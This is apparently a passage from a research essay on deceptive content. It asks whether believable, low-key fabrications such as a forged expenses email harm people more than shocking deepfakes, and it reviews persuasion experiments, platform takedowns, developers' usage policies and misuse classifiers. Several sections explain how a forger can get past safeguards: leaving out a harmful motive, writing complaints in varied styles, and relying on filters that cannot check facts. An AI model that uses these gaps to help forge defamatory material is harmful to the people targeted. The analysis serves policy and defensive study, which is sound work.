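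One group saw the genuine video with an accurate caption. A second saw the same video with a caption making the false claim. A third saw a "cheapfake", a video altered with ordinary editing, in this case by adding sound from other interviews. The last group saw a deepfake in which a voice imitator made the claim outright and an app matched von der Leyen's lips to the words. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with a version of the false claim and how much integrity they thought she had.

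| Version | Agreement with the false claim | Von der Leyen's integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine video | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine video, false caption | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 4.01 | 3.54 |

Participants found the deepfake the least credible of the four versions, about a point below the genuine video on a seven-point scale. It still spread the false belief, as the cheapfake did, and it was the only version that clearly lowered von der Leyen's rating for integrity. The experiment shows that a fake can be less credible without being less harmful, though not that deepfakes do more damage than cruder edits, because the difference in integrity ratings between the deepfake and the cheapfake could be due to chance. One possible reason the deepfake did harm despite its low credibility is that it stated the claim most directly. Hearing a politician say something offensive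 may leave an impression that a caption doesn't, even on a viewer who suspects a trick.

The deepfake had small effects on belief and on integrity, both 0.30 on the usual scale for comparing experiments, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. It did not make participants more likely to accept three related falsehoods about the EU, such as that its rules give special benefits to refugees from Christian countries.

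In other experiments, too, more advanced technology didn't make a lie more credible. In *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024), participants found deepfakes less credible than cheapfakes with a similar anti-immigration message, and neither was more credible than the same message in writing. *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* summarises an American study of fakes about Senator Elizabeth Warren. The fake videos deceived 42 per cent of participants, fake audio 44 per cent and fake text 42 per cent. The videos lowered people's opinion of Warren only slightly more than the other formats did, and they were no more provocative than ordinary attack advertisements. For a developer, this means that a text-only system can produce fabrications about as convincing as a video generator's.

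Gillian Murphy and colleagues in Ireland tested stories designed to be both plausible and damaging, which none of these other experiments did. Hedrih (2025) describes their study in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. They asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing fakes he could with public tools. The targets were Simon Harris, now deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. The researchers showed 443 people the fakes, mixed in with true stories, and asked whether they remembered the events.

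Six per cent of those who read the false story as text "remembered" it happening, compared with 14 per cent of those given home-made audio or video and 25 per cent of those given a better deepfake from a paid service. The format did matter here, perhaps because people more easily mistake a picture or a voice for a memory.

The paid-for deepfake of Harris reduced participants' willingness to vote for him by 23 per cent, and an audio version reduced it by 31 per cent, but the fakes of McDonald had no effect on voting. A plausible story that its makers considered damaging can therefore leave the target's support intact. The two stories differed in content and the two politicians have different supporters, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

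When the researchers finally asked participants to pick out the false stories, between 76 and 78 per cent identified the fakes, but 33 per cent also said that a true story was false. So part of their apparent skill at detection was general suspicion, which the question may have prompted.

### Whether small falsehoods add up

Even if a single dull fabrication does little damage, a long series of them might do more. Repeating one claim many times could have a different effect from making several different claims about the same person.

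People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, an effect psychologists call illusory truth. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, found that repetition raised belief at every level of plausibility, so the effect should not be limited to low-key fabrications. The observed effect was largest for ambiguous statements, but the researchers attributed this to the way the measurements work, not to any resistance to absurd claims.

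A calculation with odds shows how both results can be true. Suppose each repetition multiplies a trustee's odds of believing a claim by 1.5. The first repetition raises belief in the padded expenses from 20 to 27 per cent, and belief in the poisoning from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent. Only the first change is large enough to notice. If later repetitions worked as well as the first, which probably overstates their effect, belief in the expenses claim would pass 50 per cent after 4 repetitions and belief in the poisoning after 18. So repetition can increase the odds of belief by the same factor for plausible and implausible claims, but a forger needs far fewer repetitions to get a plausible one believed.

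Evidence conflicts on whether repeated exposure to deepfakes makes people more likely to believe them. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* reports on a study of 8,070 people in eight countries. One of the videos was a viral deepfake in which Kim Kardashian seems to say that she manipulates people online for money. People who had already seen it on social media were more likely to believe its claim when they saw it again. But the researchers did not choose who had seen it before, and people who spend time where such videos circulate may be more inclined to believe them anyway.

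In the week-long experiment on Pelosi and Buma, the researchers controlled who saw a video twice. A second viewing further damaged Pelosi's reputation but did not make the video more believable. Her words may have been too far out of character for one extra viewing to make a visible difference to belief, as in the poisoning example.

None of these experiments tested a series of different claims about one person. In theory, such a series could change belief a lot. Suppose the trustees think there is a 5 per cent chance that the finance manager is dishonest, and then receive four minor complaints about her. Each complaint is three times as likely to arrive if she is dishonest as if she is honest. One complaint raises their estimate to 14 per cent, and all four raise it to 81 per cent if the trustees treat them as independent. If they learn that one person wrote all four, their estimate should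 fall back to 14 per cent or lower. An AI system can make them less likely to find this out by writing each complaint in a different style.

### Old fakes and the media of 2026

Most of these deepfakes date from 2021 to 2023, and many had visible or audible faults. The Pelosi and Buma videos used voice actors and had small visual glitches that an attentive viewer could notice. An ordinary user in 2026 can make a far more realistic fake in minutes, so people would probably accept current fakes more often than they accepted these.

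Better technology should help implausible fakes more than plausible ones. Nearly 70 per cent of viewers accepted the plausible Pelosi speech despite its faults, because they had no reason to look for any. Viewers of the implausible speeches did look, and many mentioned signs of manipulation. Some of them would probably have accepted the video if there had been no signs to find. But many also objected that Pelosi would never say such things, and more realistic lip movements would not remove that objection. Hameleers and colleagues expect implausible content to keep arousing suspicion however good the technology becomes. The gap between plausible and implausible fakes may therefore have narrowed since 2022, but it is unlikely to have closed.

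Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that the technology could already produce a convincing fake of an unfamiliar person. Without a warning, the face-swapped confession made Carter look as guilty as the real one did, and 87.5 per cent of participants believed the AI-generated confession by the vegan influencer, compared with 83.3 per cent for the genuine version. Participants had never seen either person, so they could not notice that a voice or a gesture was wrong. Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* reports a similar result from 2026 with publicly available tools. The researchers chose a fictional policy issue, so viewers had no firm opinions for the videos to contradict.

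Most private people resemble Carter more than Pelosi. Strangers know nothing about them, so almost any ordinary misdeed will seem possible. Family, friends and colleagues would notice something out of character, but their belief can also do the most harm. Trustees who have worked with the finance manager for ten years may notice that she would never call a colleague "mate", but a new chair might not.

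Many people now know that AI can imitate anyone, and this knowledge may act like the general warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment. That warning lowered participants' average rating of Carter's guilt from 2.14 to 0.73 when they saw the deepfake, and from 2.18 to 1.49 when they saw his genuine confession. It did not make them more likely to say that the deepfake was fake. If trustees in 2026 are already this wary, both forged and real recordings will persuade them less than the early experiments imply. Even with the general warning, participants who saw the deepfake rated Carter about a point guiltier than those who never heard the confession.

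## Which fabrications spread, and which are caught and corrected

In experiments, researchers decide how many people see a fake. Online, its reach depends on how eagerly people share it and how long it stays up. A shocking fabrication gives people a reason to share it, so it may spread further, but a dull one may stay up longer because nobody has a reason to report it.

Multiplying a fake's average daily views by its days online gives a rough estimate of its total views. Suppose a shocking fake of the finance manager gets 50,000 views a day and the platform removes it after 2 days, while a dull one gets 4,000 views a day and stays up for 40 days. The dull fake gets 160,000 views in total, compared with 100,000 for the shocking one, because it stays up 20 times as long.

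### Outrage and interest

In the best-known study of how falsehoods spread, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) found that false rumours travelled further on Twitter than true ones. They suggested novelty as one reason. But their main result compares false rumours with true ones, so it doesn't show whether a shocking falsehood travels further than a dull one.

In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) studied moral outrage, which they define as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong. They analysed more than a million Facebook links and about 44,500 tweets. On Twitter, the odds of an outraged response were between 1.35 and 2.66 times as high for links from sources of misinformation as for links from trustworthy sources. Posts that drew outrage also got more shares. However, widely shared tweets attract more replies, which makes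 an outraged reply more likely, so sharing may partly explain the outrage.

An experiment with 730 Americans avoided this problem. The researchers chose 20 headlines, some true and some false, that provoked either a lot of outrage or a little, and asked participants how likely they were to share each one. Participants were more willing to share the outrageous headlines, whether or not they were true. In a parallel experiment with 745 people, outrage had no clear effect on how well participants told true headlines from false ones. Outrage therefore seems to give a shocking fabrication an advantage over a dull one, but not over shocking news that is true.

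Sharing a falsehood also damaged the sharer's reputation in four experiments with 3,656 people, reported in *Why do so few people share fake news?* (Altay, Hacquin and Mercier, 2020). The damage was hard to repair and occurred even when the story suited the audience's politics. This should discourage people more from sharing absurd fabrications than believable ones, because someone who shares a believable fake can say that anybody would have fallen for it. But McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that people who share outrageous falsehoods can excuse themselves too, by saying they only meant that the story was outrageous if true.

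In three further experiments, 904 participants rated how interesting news stories would be if they were true. People were more willing to share stories they rated as interesting if true, and also stories they thought were accurate. They rated fake news as less accurate than real news but more interesting if true, and on balance they were more willing to share the real news.

A forger faces a trade-off between making a story interesting and making it believable. Almost anyone would be interested to hear that a charity's finance manager had poisoned her predecessor, but few would believe it. A claim that she padded her travel expenses is easy to believe, but it would interest only people who know her or the charity. A dull fabrication about a private person is unlikely to go viral, but it may still harm her if it reaches the charity's trustees.

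### Conflicting evidence on believability

Two studies of misleading posts on Twitter (now X) reached opposite conclusions about whether believable ones spread further. *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 13,732 tweets from 2021 and early 2022. Volunteers in Birdwatch, Twitter's fact-checking scheme, had recorded whether each tweet was easy to believe and whether it might do considerable harm. After adjusting for differences such as the author's number of followers, the researchers found that believable tweets got 217 per cent more retweets than unbelievable ones, while harmful tweets got 41 per cent fewer than harmless ones. On this evidence, believable but fairly trivial falsehoods spread furthest.

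Two years later, the same researchers and a colleague published *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025), a study of 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025. Posts of medium or high believability got fewer likes and views than posts of low believability. Seven per cent of the posts were AI-generated, and 77 per cent of these were low in believability, compared with 62 per cent of the others. After similar adjustments, the AI-generated posts got 12 per cent more views and 16 per cent more reposts than the others. They were also about twice as likely to be about entertainment, so many people may have shared them for fun.

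The studies may disagree because they measured believability differently. The Birdwatch volunteers called 94 per cent of tweets believable, which left only about 800 unbelievable ones for comparison. When seven outsiders rated a sample from 1 to 5, the "believable" tweets averaged 3.61 and the others 3.25, a small difference. In the later study, a language model judged most posts hard to believe. Human coders largely agreed with the model when they compared pairs of posts, but nobody asked the people who originally saw the posts how believable they found them.

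Fact-checking may also explain some of the difference. During the first study, most Twitter users could read Birdwatch notes only on a separate website. By the second, Birdwatch had become Community Notes, and X displayed notes on posts once enough users with differing views had rated them as helpful. All the posts in the second study had such a note. If notes slow believable posts more than others, they could have reduced the advantage of believable posts.

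Both studies leave out falsehoods that nobody challenged, because a post was included only if at least one user had written a note about it. An invented quotation that fooled everyone who read it would not be in either dataset. The studies therefore cannot be used to measure how far the most successful low-key fabrications spread.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) largely avoided this problem by including stories that fact-checkers had not flagged. In experiments with 18,725 participants in total, they measured how 130 headlines changed people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Headlines discouraged people most when they strongly suggested that the vaccine was bad for one's health, whether or not they were true.

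The researchers then used crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that Facebook users viewed widely in the first three months of 2021. They combined each link's predicted effect with its number of views among about 233 million American users to produce the estimates of 2.28 percentage points per user for unflagged sceptical stories and 0.05 for flagged misinformation, a 46-fold difference.

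The difference came from exposure. CIDRAP reports that flagged falsehoods received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, or 0.3 per cent. A *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination received 54.9 million views. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the story said the cause of death was uncertain, but its headline implied that the vaccine was responsible.

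Some of this difference in exposure could be due to moderation. Facebook can show flagged posts to fewer people, which would reduce their total harm without making them less dangerous per view. In 2026, Rebecca Stimson of Meta, Facebook's parent company, told the parliamentary Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that this could reduce engagement by 80 to 90 per cent (*Oral evidence*, 2026). If it had reduced views of the flagged vaccine links by as much, they would have had five to ten times as many views without it. Even then, the unflagged stories would have had about five to nine times as much effect as the flagged links. This calculation is rough, because engagement is not the same as views and Stimson was describing Meta's practice five years later.

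The study is weaker evidence about fabrications than the 46-fold figure suggests. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) points out that the *Tribune* story was true, as was much of the other unflagged content. The study was also about a vaccine, not a person's reputation. Flagged falsehoods were more persuasive per view, so the study doesn't support the idea that a mild claim persuades people better than an extreme one. It does suggest that moderators can miss most of the damage if they look only for the most blatant falsehoods. This may not apply to the finance manager, because an invented expenses email has no newspaper to bring it tens of millions of readers.

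### Partly true stories are harder to correct

Corrections may not work equally well for every kind of falsehood. *Covid-19 disinformation* describes an experiment on this by Hameleers, Edda Humprecht, Judith Möller and Jula Lühring. In July 2020, they showed 1,490 people in Germany news stories about the pandemic, one about refugees arriving by bus in Mannheim and the other about whether runners spread the virus.

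Each story had three versions. In the first story, the accurate version said the refugees had followed social distancing rules. The partly false version also reported their arrival but said they had stood too close together. The completely false version accused them of holding illegal parties. Participants rated how credible the stories were and how much they agreed with them. Some then read a fact check before answering further questions. The table shows the estimated effects, in points on seven-point scales, relative to the accurate version.

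| Story | Version | Credibility before the fact check | Effect of the fact check on perceived inaccuracy | Effect of the fact check on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees | Partly false | −0.53 | +2.08 | +0.01 |
| Refugees | Completely false | −1.55 | +2.77 | −0.79 |
| Runners | Partly false | −1.05 | +2.20 | +0.07 |
| Runners | Completely false | −1.78 | +2.69 | −0.68 |

Fact checks made people see both partly false and completely false stories as much less accurate, though the partly false ones lost less credibility. Agreement fell only for the completely false stories, so people could accept that a partly false story was inaccurate and still hold the opinion it supported.

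This may be because a correction of a partly false story has to concede that some of it is true. The refugees, for example, really had arrived by bus. If the forged email mentions the finance manager's real trip to Leeds, an investigator has to confirm the trip while denying the padded claim. A trustee may remember that part of the email was true.

The size of these effects needs some caution because the estimates come from models that take account of participants' existing views and are not simple differences between averages. People who already disliked refugees or runners found the false stories more credible than others did. The partly and completely false versions also differed in tone and extremity, so the amount of truth may not explain the whole result. Neither story accused a named person.

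Hameleers concludes that subtle disinformation may be more dangerous, partly because it reaches a wider audience. The experiment supports the claim that subtle disinformation is more credible to people and harder to correct, but didn't measure its reach.

Exposing one falsehood may also do little to stop the next. Full Fact's *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms* (2025) reports that in about three months the charity checked at least 45 new claims about invented British government policies, including night-time curfews and "NHS access cards". Full Fact had already exposed this type of story in September, but new versions were still spreading widely in late December. Each correction dealt with a single invented policy, and the people making up the stories could invent another.

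### Doctors who seemed to sell supplements

On 11 August 2025, a colleague emailed David Taylor-Robinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool who specialises in children's health, to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. According to Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025), somebody had altered footage of him at a conference so that he seemed to discuss "thermometer leg", supposedly a menopause symptom in which women stick a leg out of bed to cool down, and then recommend a probiotic.

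The video was plausible and inoffensive. Taylor-Robinson is not an expert on menopause, but few viewers would have known that. One commented, "Exactly what I'm going through." A friend of Taylor-Robinson's told him that his own wife had almost believed it until their daughter said it was a fake.

The university reported the videos to TikTok, which found no violation of its rules. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported them too, and a couple of days later TikTok decided that the videos did break its rules. It limited their visibility but left them up. It banned the account permanently only after Full Fact wrote to the company on 24 September, 44 days after the colleague's email. By then the video about thermometer leg had more than 365,000 views. TikTok said a moderation error caused the delay.

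TikTok's representative, Alistair Law, told the parliamentary committee that 99.3 per cent of the rule-breaking content TikTok removed between July and September 2025 came down before any user reported it, and 90 per cent before anyone had seen it. The fake videos of Taylor-Robinson were online during those same months. The figures include only content that TikTok recognises as breaking its rules, so its moderators had no reason to count the videos as failures while they believed them acceptable.

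The same account had posted eight videos of Duncan Selbie, a former head of Public Health England. Selbie doesn't use social media and didn't know about them until Full Fact contacted him. The fakes put both men's reputations at risk, but Full Fact did not report that either had lost work or income. Viewers may have been in more danger. Sean Mackey, a Stanford professor who was also targeted, warned that people could abandon treatments that work. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) reports that accounts with AI-generated doctors were still thriving in 2026.

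### George Freeman's false defection

In October 2025, a video appeared to show the Conservative MP George Freeman saying he was "crossing the floor to join Reform UK", a rival party. Full Fact's *Video of George Freeman MP announcing defection to Reform UK is fake* traced the footage to a genuine video about the coronavirus that Freeman had posted in April 2020. Another Conservative MP, Danny Kruger, had defected to Reform the month before, which made the claim more plausible. The claim was also inoffensive in the ordinary sense, since politicians do change parties.

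Yet the video provoked outrage. Freeman told The Observer (*Deepfakes are undermining faith in politics*, 2026) that friends and colleagues who believed it had called him "unrepeatable names" and accused him of betraying them. This complicates the idea that shocking fakes have an advantage in spreading, because a fabrication with no offensive content can still cause outrage if its audience cares enough about the claim.

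Freeman says that Meta told him the video broke none of its guidelines. Stimson later told the committee that Meta's fact-checkers had labelled it and that the company had shown it to fewer people. At the same hearing, on 24 March 2026, Freeman said the video was still on YouTube, five months after it first appeared. He had also gone to the police, but found that no law prohibited using someone else's identity in this way.

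It is unclear how many people saw the video. The study of 112 fact checks recorded about 2,000 views, but that count may not include every copy, since Full Fact reported that people had shared the video widely and Freeman said it was "going viral". When a representative of X said the company considered whether a fake caused "widespread confusion" on the platform, Freeman replied that his constituents had been very confused, even if the country as a whole had not.

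Freeman remained a Conservative MP, and there is no evidence that the video cost him votes. Its anonymous maker said it was meant to show that people can't tell fact from fiction (Robson and Sennitt, 2025, *Fake AI video of Norfolk MP sparks police action*). The same month, a fake video showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the Irish presidential election days before the vote, which she won. So a believable fake can cause confusion without changing the result.

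### The principal and the Senate candidate

The fake recording of Eric Eiswert, the Maryland school principal, was both plausible and offensive. It caused an outcry as soon as it circulated in January 2024, but police did not announce until April that it was fake and that they had charged the school's athletic director. Shock can therefore draw attention to a fabrication quickly without helping anybody disprove it. Eiswert had left the school long before the athletic director was sentenced to jail.

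Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, describes a September 2026 campaign advertisement by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas. In it, a realistic AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, delivers remarks on biological sex, God and Christianity. Talarico had made remarks like these, but the advertisement combined them, removed some of their context and changed some of the wording.

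The advertisement was plausible because it was partly true, and it was probably offensive to many religious voters. The campaign released it openly, so detecting it was hardly a problem. Correcting it would be harder, because Talarico could not simply deny the remarks, and explaining which words he had really said would mean repeating the most controversial ones. The COVID-19 experiment suggests that voters might accept such an explanation but keep the opinion they had formed.

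Walker's report includes no figures on how many people saw the advertisement or whether it changed their votes. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thought Paxton would probably have done better to use the real quotations, because using AI risked a backlash. If she was right, the fabrication may have harmed its maker as well as its target. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, was more worried that politicians would dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

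### Fakes that never come to light

These cases don't settle whether dull fakes last longer than shocking ones. Fakes of Taylor-Robinson and Freeman stayed online for weeks or months, but so did many of the sexual images that Grok produced. Nobody has compared how quickly platforms remove the two kinds when they reach similar numbers of people. Fabrications that nobody has exposed may last longest, but there are no public records of them.

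Some fakes may remain hidden because nobody tells their targets. A colleague told Taylor-Robinson, angry friends told Freeman, and fact-checkers told Selbie. If nobody had told them, they could not have complained to a platform or denied anything. A shocking fake is probably more likely to make somebody contact its target, in sympathy or anger.

Perhaps nobody will contact the finance manager about the forged expenses email. It isn't on any platform, so moderators can't remove it and volunteers can't add a note. The trustees might even keep it from her while they investigate. If they then didn't renew her contract and never explained why, she would have no chance to tell them she didn't write it.

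## What current misuse policies and classifiers catch

Because the forged email never passes through a platform, the best chance to stop it may come when somebody asks a chatbot to write it. Whether the chatbot declines depends on the developer's written policy, what its filters can detect and how the model responds in practice. The filters may miss a request that the policy forbids, and the model may refuse one that the policy doesn't mention.

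### Written policies cover believable falsehoods

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply to everyone who uses the company's services. Several of the prohibitions concern neither sex nor offensiveness. The company does not define the terms in the policies, so the middle column of this table gives their ordinary meaning.

| Prohibited use | What makes it a violation | Does it cover the expenses email? |
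|---|---|---|
| Non-consensual intimate content | Sexual content without consent | No |
| Harassment or intimidation | Hostile treatment of a person | Perhaps |
| Using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Lack of consent, and a chance that people take it as real | Doubtful, as the email uses neither face nor voice |
| Impersonation | Posing as someone else | Yes |
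| Defamation | A damaging falsehood about a person | Yes |
| Deceit or fraud | An attempt to mislead | Yes |

The likeness rule comes closest to the believability view, but it doesn't define what makes a fake confusing. A reviewer who considered only whether the footage looks real would rate the three fake Pelosi speeches as equally serious, because they all used the same footage. A reviewer who also considered what Pelosi seems to say would treat the plausible speech as the clearest violation.

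OpenAI also bans the use of its services for political campaigning, whether the content is true or false. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that Anthropic has replaced its own blanket prohibitions on political content with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses. This is the kind of change that supporters of the believability view want.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to individual users, businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' customers. An earlier version banned using Anthropic's products to "create and disseminate deceptive or misleading information" about a person, which describes a polite false email as well as a lurid one. It also banned humiliating people and depicting sexual violence or gratuitous gore, so it covered both plausible and shocking fabrications.

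Google and xAI have also had rules of both kinds. Google's December 2024 policy prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery and impersonating someone to deceive. In January 2025, xAI banned pornographic depictions of people's likenesses, a year before Grok undressed women in images on request. Even a clear ban on explicit content may therefore have little effect on what a product does.

Developers' written policies do cover believable falsehoods. But these policies are rules for users, and a forger can ignore them, so developers also need to give the model and its filters their own instructions.

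### What developers tell the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the instructions the company wants its models to follow. Its section on sensitive content prohibits the model from producing erotica, depictions of non-consensual sex or extreme gore, except in suitable contexts such as news or medicine. OpenAI was considering a "grown-up mode" at the time, but said it would keep a hard line against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

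OpenAI was more cautious about deception. It said its usage policies prohibit spamming, scamming and some other things that the Model Spec does not specifically address. These violations are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour "because they are about how content is used after it is generated". OpenAI therefore deals with them mainly at the system level, for example by monitoring for unusual activity.

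This explanation fits the forged email well, because the same words could be a forgery, a scene in a novel or an exercise for trainee auditors, depending on what the user does with them. But on de Ruiter's and Benn's accounts, a sexual picture of the finance manager made without her consent wrongs her whatever the user does with it.

Under the 2025 instructions, the model should also refuse to help with illicit behaviour when the user reveals an illicit purpose. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule applies, it should usually assume good intentions and comply, and it should never ask users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. In OpenAI's example, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who merely asks, but not for one who says they want to build the bomb.

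Suppose one user asks for an email in which a named colleague admits to padding her expenses, and says it is "so that the trustees will sack her". Another asks for the same email but gives no reason. Under these instructions, the model should refuse the first user and would probably help the second. A forger is therefore more likely to get help by leaving out the motive. Leaving it out doesn't help someone who wants a sexual picture of her, because the request itself describes the forbidden content.

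OpenAI has written at least one rule against text that is manipulative without being offensive. In one example, a user asks for a letter that plays on the insecurities of "my neighbor John" to turn him against the mayor. The model should decline and offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at a particular person. The requested letter need not contain a rude word, but the model can recognise the problem because the user has named both the target and the method.

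The Model Spec also mentioned false and damaging information about people as an example of the model's own mistakes, which the model should avoid by checking facts and expressing uncertainty. Those precautions help when a user wants the truth but do little when the user asks the model to write something false.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to exercise good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the values, minimising harm, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. OpenAI also added guidance on using earlier conversations and other context to infer what a user intends. Both changes bring the Model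 Spec closer to the likely-consequences view.

The practical difference may be small. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the basic red lines unchanged. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A request for a courteous email with no stated purpose is a difficult case because the most natural reading is innocent.

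Anthropic relies more heavily on judgment. It writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, partly because rules may not cover unforeseen situations. A model trained this way doesn't need a category called "forged expenses confession" to recognize that an email could get somebody fired. But it would still lack the facts about the user and the trustees that a human reviewer would need.

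The charge has some merit when applied to the models' instructions. OpenAI's 2025 text gave definite rules for erotica and gore but left at least some kinds of deception to other safeguards. The newer emphasis on consequences and judgment could reduce that difference, but only tests of the models can show whether it has.

### Consent, labels and complaints

Developers have more to check in images and videos than in text. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) required a person's explicit consent before anyone edited an image of them. It also banned images made to impersonate or harm the person shown, and any use of the tools to mislead others, including hiding that AI had made an image.

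The same page separately listed what OpenAI would remove from the public feed of Sora, its video generator. The list included realistic graphic violence and sexual acts, extremely offensive language, dangerous stunts, the stigmatisation of body types and encouragement to use harmful drugs. Nothing on it described a calm, realistic video of the finance manager admitting to padded expenses. Such a video would have broken the general rules on impersonation and misleading content, which also applied to the feed, so OpenAI could have removed it. But a moderator working from the feed list would have had no reason to examine it closely.

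OpenAI treated public figures differently. Its image generator could often depict them from a text prompt, and those who objected could fill in a form to opt out. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay about the generator's launch, explains that the company created the opt-out list because it did not want to decide who was important enough for special protection. The list avoids difficult judgments about news and satire, but it protects only people who know about it and use it.

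For private people, OpenAI later relied on the user's word. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, users could upload a photograph of a person and turn it into a video after attesting that the person had consented. This requirement might remind an honest user to ask for consent, but it is unlikely to stop a forger who is prepared to deceive a board of trustees.

Labels deal with believability more directly. OpenAI attached visible and invisible signals to every Sora video, including metadata in an industry-standard format, and kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. These measures apply equally to shocking and dull videos. But viewers may disregard a label even when they see it, as some participants in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments did. A text email can't carry a moving watermark, and anyone can copy its words into a new message.

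OpenAI has sometimes changed its rules in response to offence. In October 2025, it paused Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made clips that depicted him in "disrespectful" ways (quoted in Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Halts Sora MLK Videos*). The company and King's estate announced the pause together. MPR News (2025) reported that OpenAI had also introduced new policies in response to concerns from Hollywood studios, unions and talent agencies.

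However, offence may not have been the only reason. King's estate and the studios had rights to protect and could get OpenAI's attention, while most private people cannot. Fortune (2025) reported that Sora users also made ordinary, believable clips, such as fake doorbell footage, and that advocacy groups worried about realistic deepfakes as well as non-consensual images. A developer that waits for complaints will hear less often about ordinary fakes of private people, because the people shown may never learn of them.

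Social media platforms have had similar difficulties. In 2023, a Facebook user posted a video of Joe Biden, then US president, edited so that he seemed to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta left it up because its rule on manipulated media covered only AI-made videos in which people appeared to say things they hadn't said. This video was edited without AI and showed an action, not speech. In February 2024, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the video broke no rule but criticised the rule as incoherent. The rule depended on the editing technique, but you can't tell from the technique whether viewers believe a video or how much damage it does.

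In June 2025, the Oversight Board decided a case about a deepfake of the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoting an online game. Meta prohibited impersonating famous people to defraud others, but only specialist teams could enforce the rule, not the reviewers who handled most reports. The Board told Meta to give those reviewers signs to look for.

Since 2024, YouTube has let people request the removal of AI-made imitations of their face or voice. It considers, among other things, whether the imitation is realistic and whether it is parody. This test is similar to OpenAI's likeness rule, but YouTube applies it only after somebody has found the video and complained.

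### Why a filter misses a polite falsehood

A misuse classifier has only the words or pixels it is given. It can detect nudity from these, but whether a statement is false depends on facts outside the text. For example, a finance manager could write "I've been adding a little to my travel claims since March" as a confession, or a forger could write it in the manager's name. The classifier would produce the same result in both cases because the input is identical.

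Suppose, as before, that 2 in 100 requests for emails in a named person's style are harmful, and that forgers word their requests just as everyone else does. The wording then has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it gives the classifier no information. Out of 1,000 requests, 20 come from forgers. A classifier set to stop 90 per cent of those will stop 18, along with 882 of the 980 honest requests. By Bayes' rule, only 2 per cent of the requests it stops will be harmful, the same share as among all requests. Adjusting the classifier's sensitivity changes how many requests it stops, but not the share that are harmful.

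However, forgers may give themselves away. Suppose they are 20 times as likely as honest users to ask for an email to look as though somebody had forwarded it. Among requests with this feature, the harmful share would rise from 2 to 29 per cent. A filter can therefore catch forgers who carelessly reveal something about their purpose. It does not need such clues to catch requests for naked pictures.

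The same problem affects training. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers filter out training data related to prohibited requests. It quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, an earlier model, in which the company says it reduced the amount of inappropriate erotic content in the training data and then trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. A model that has seen little erotica may write it badly. Developers could not remove workplace emails in the same way without making the model worse at ordinary office work, and a model that can write a genuine apology for an expenses error can also forge one.

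### Which filters look for defamation

OpenAI offers outside developers a moderation tool, and the version it released in 2024 scores text for harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence. It has no category for defamation or impersonation. For images, it covers only self-harm, sexual content and violence. A developer who relied on this tool alone would mostly be screening for shocking content and could miss a plausible fabrication about a real person. OpenAI may use other classifiers on its own products, so it may be able to detect more than this list shows.

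Some other lists include defamation. Meta added it in 2024 to Llama Guard 3, a free classifier that checks both users' requests and a model's answers. Meta defines it there as content that is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. MLCommons, an industry consortium, made defamation one of the 12 hazards in AILuminate, its 2024 benchmark for chatbot safety.

This definition doesn't require the content to be offensive, and in principle it covers the expenses email. But the only proof that the email is false may be in the charity's accounts, which the classifier cannot consult. It may not even be able to tell from the finance manager's name whether she is a real person or a character in a story. A false claim that a famous politician has gone to prison is easier to check, because the classifier's training data may include information about the politician.

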